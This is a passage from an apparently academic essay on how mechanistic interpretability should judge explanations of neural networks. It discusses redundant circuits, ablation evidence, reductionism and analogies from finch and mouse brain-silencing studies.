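One can go further and judge explanations only by their use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list pragmatic utility as a form of fruitfulness, with examples such as removing knowledge from a model or building more robust classifiers. By this standard, the evidence needed for a redundant circuit depends on the task. Knowing about $A$ and $C$ is enough to predict the model's answers on ordinary prompts. Removing the behaviour by editing the sources also requires knowing about $B$, because editing $A$ alone would leave the behaviour unchanged.

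The weakness of the pragmatic standard is that the uses of an explanation change. An explanation that has worked well for prediction may fail the first time someone uses it to edit the model, and its earlier predictions would not have revealed the problem.

Pluralism allows one researcher to describe heads and another to describe weight pieces, but two accounts that make contradictory predictions about the same experiment can't both be right, whatever their purpose. For example, "$C$ reads only $A$" predicts a logit difference of 0 when $A$ is ablated, while "$C$ needs either" predicts 6.

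Williams and colleagues also want researchers to make more use of behaviour, including edge cases and patterns of failure. This suggests a way to look for redundancy without ablating anything. If $A$ and $B$ get the same information from different cues in the text, researchers could write some prompts with only $A$'s cue and others with only $B$'s. If the model succeeds on both kinds, and its activations show that only $A$ or only $B$ carries the information each time, that is evidence of redundancy from states the network reaches without intervention.

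### Can a complex system be reduced to its parts?

In 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability as reductionist, arguing that complex systems resist reduction to their parts. Neural networks support their argument in some ways. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, researchers know every weight and operation in a network but still don't understand how the whole works.

Williams and colleagues reply that the charge of reductionism is mistaken, because a mechanistic explanation can span several levels and need not treat the lowest as the most important. Kästner and Crook answer a related worry about size by arguing that nobody needs to inspect all 175 billion parameters of GPT-3 one by one, because researchers look for patterns that involve many parameters and recur throughout the network.

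These replies are convincing objections to the claim that explaining a mechanism means adding up its smallest parts. But they don't show that a particular network has a description, at any level, that is both accurate and short enough to understand. That is an empirical question, and the example of the building with the coin-tossed light shows that the answer could be no. Ayonrinde and Jaburi optimistically conjecture that people can understand whatever is important in a network's behaviour, but they offer no argument for this.

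An opponent of reduction could accept evidence of redundancy that doesn't identify specific parts. If a behaviour survives the ablation of many large random sets of components, the system has some redundancy for that behaviour. This helps predict how robust the behaviour is to random damage, but not which small set of components is the one whose removal would destroy it. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour would need to know that.

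### From causal relevance to organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are less concerned with defining an explanation than with the steps that lead to one. After checking how far a result depends on the method of measurement, they ask five questions:

- Is this the right kind of component for explaining the behaviour?
- Does the model use the information that the component carries?
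- What does the component do with it?
- How do the components' roles depend on each other?
- What stays the same across tasks, training runs and models?

An ablation can show that a component is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues stress that this doesn't identify the component's role. They give the example of zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once. Permanent damage to the region also disrupts singing, but the bird recovers. They explain that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect doesn't measure what the region itself does.

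They compare this with self-repair in language models, but self-repair makes a component look less important than its direct contribution, whereas sudden silencing made the song region look more important than it was. The finch result is closer to spoofing, in which a misleading replacement value disrupts later components. A network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so nothing corresponds to the birds' recovery unless researchers train the damaged network further. If brief training restored the behaviour, the component wouldn't be indispensable, although the network might have learned a new mechanism.

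A study of mice shows how to get from the roles of components to their organisation. While a mouse waits to move, neural activity in both hemispheres of one part of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Each hemisphere might maintain this activity alone, the two might be redundant, or each might depend on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity was disturbed but recovered quickly afterwards. When they silenced both, it didn't recover by the end of the waiting period.

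Hu and colleagues report that the results support two partly redundant modules, one in each hemisphere, that can each maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. The silenced hemisphere recovered, which should not have happened if each hemisphere relied only on its own activity. If neither could work without the other, silencing one should have permanently disrupted both.

The experimenters could conclude this because they measured brain activity as well as behaviour. Internal activity also needs to be measured for $A$ and $B$, because all four ablation results, 6, 6, 6 and 0, are consistent with two arrangements. Both sources may be active all the time, or $B$ may be inactive until $A$ fails. Measuring $B$'s activation before and after ablating $A$ would distinguish them. Researchers could also look for the kind of restoration seen in the mice by overwriting $A$'s signal at one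 layer and checking whether the information reappears in later layers.

Once we know what $B$ does, the last of the five questions remains. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms of circuits stay fairly constant during training and across model sizes, even when different components carry them out. Researchers could retrain the network from several random starting points and repeat the ablations. If each new network also had two sources for the same information, but in different heads, a general explanation of the behaviour should include the redundancy but not the particular heads.
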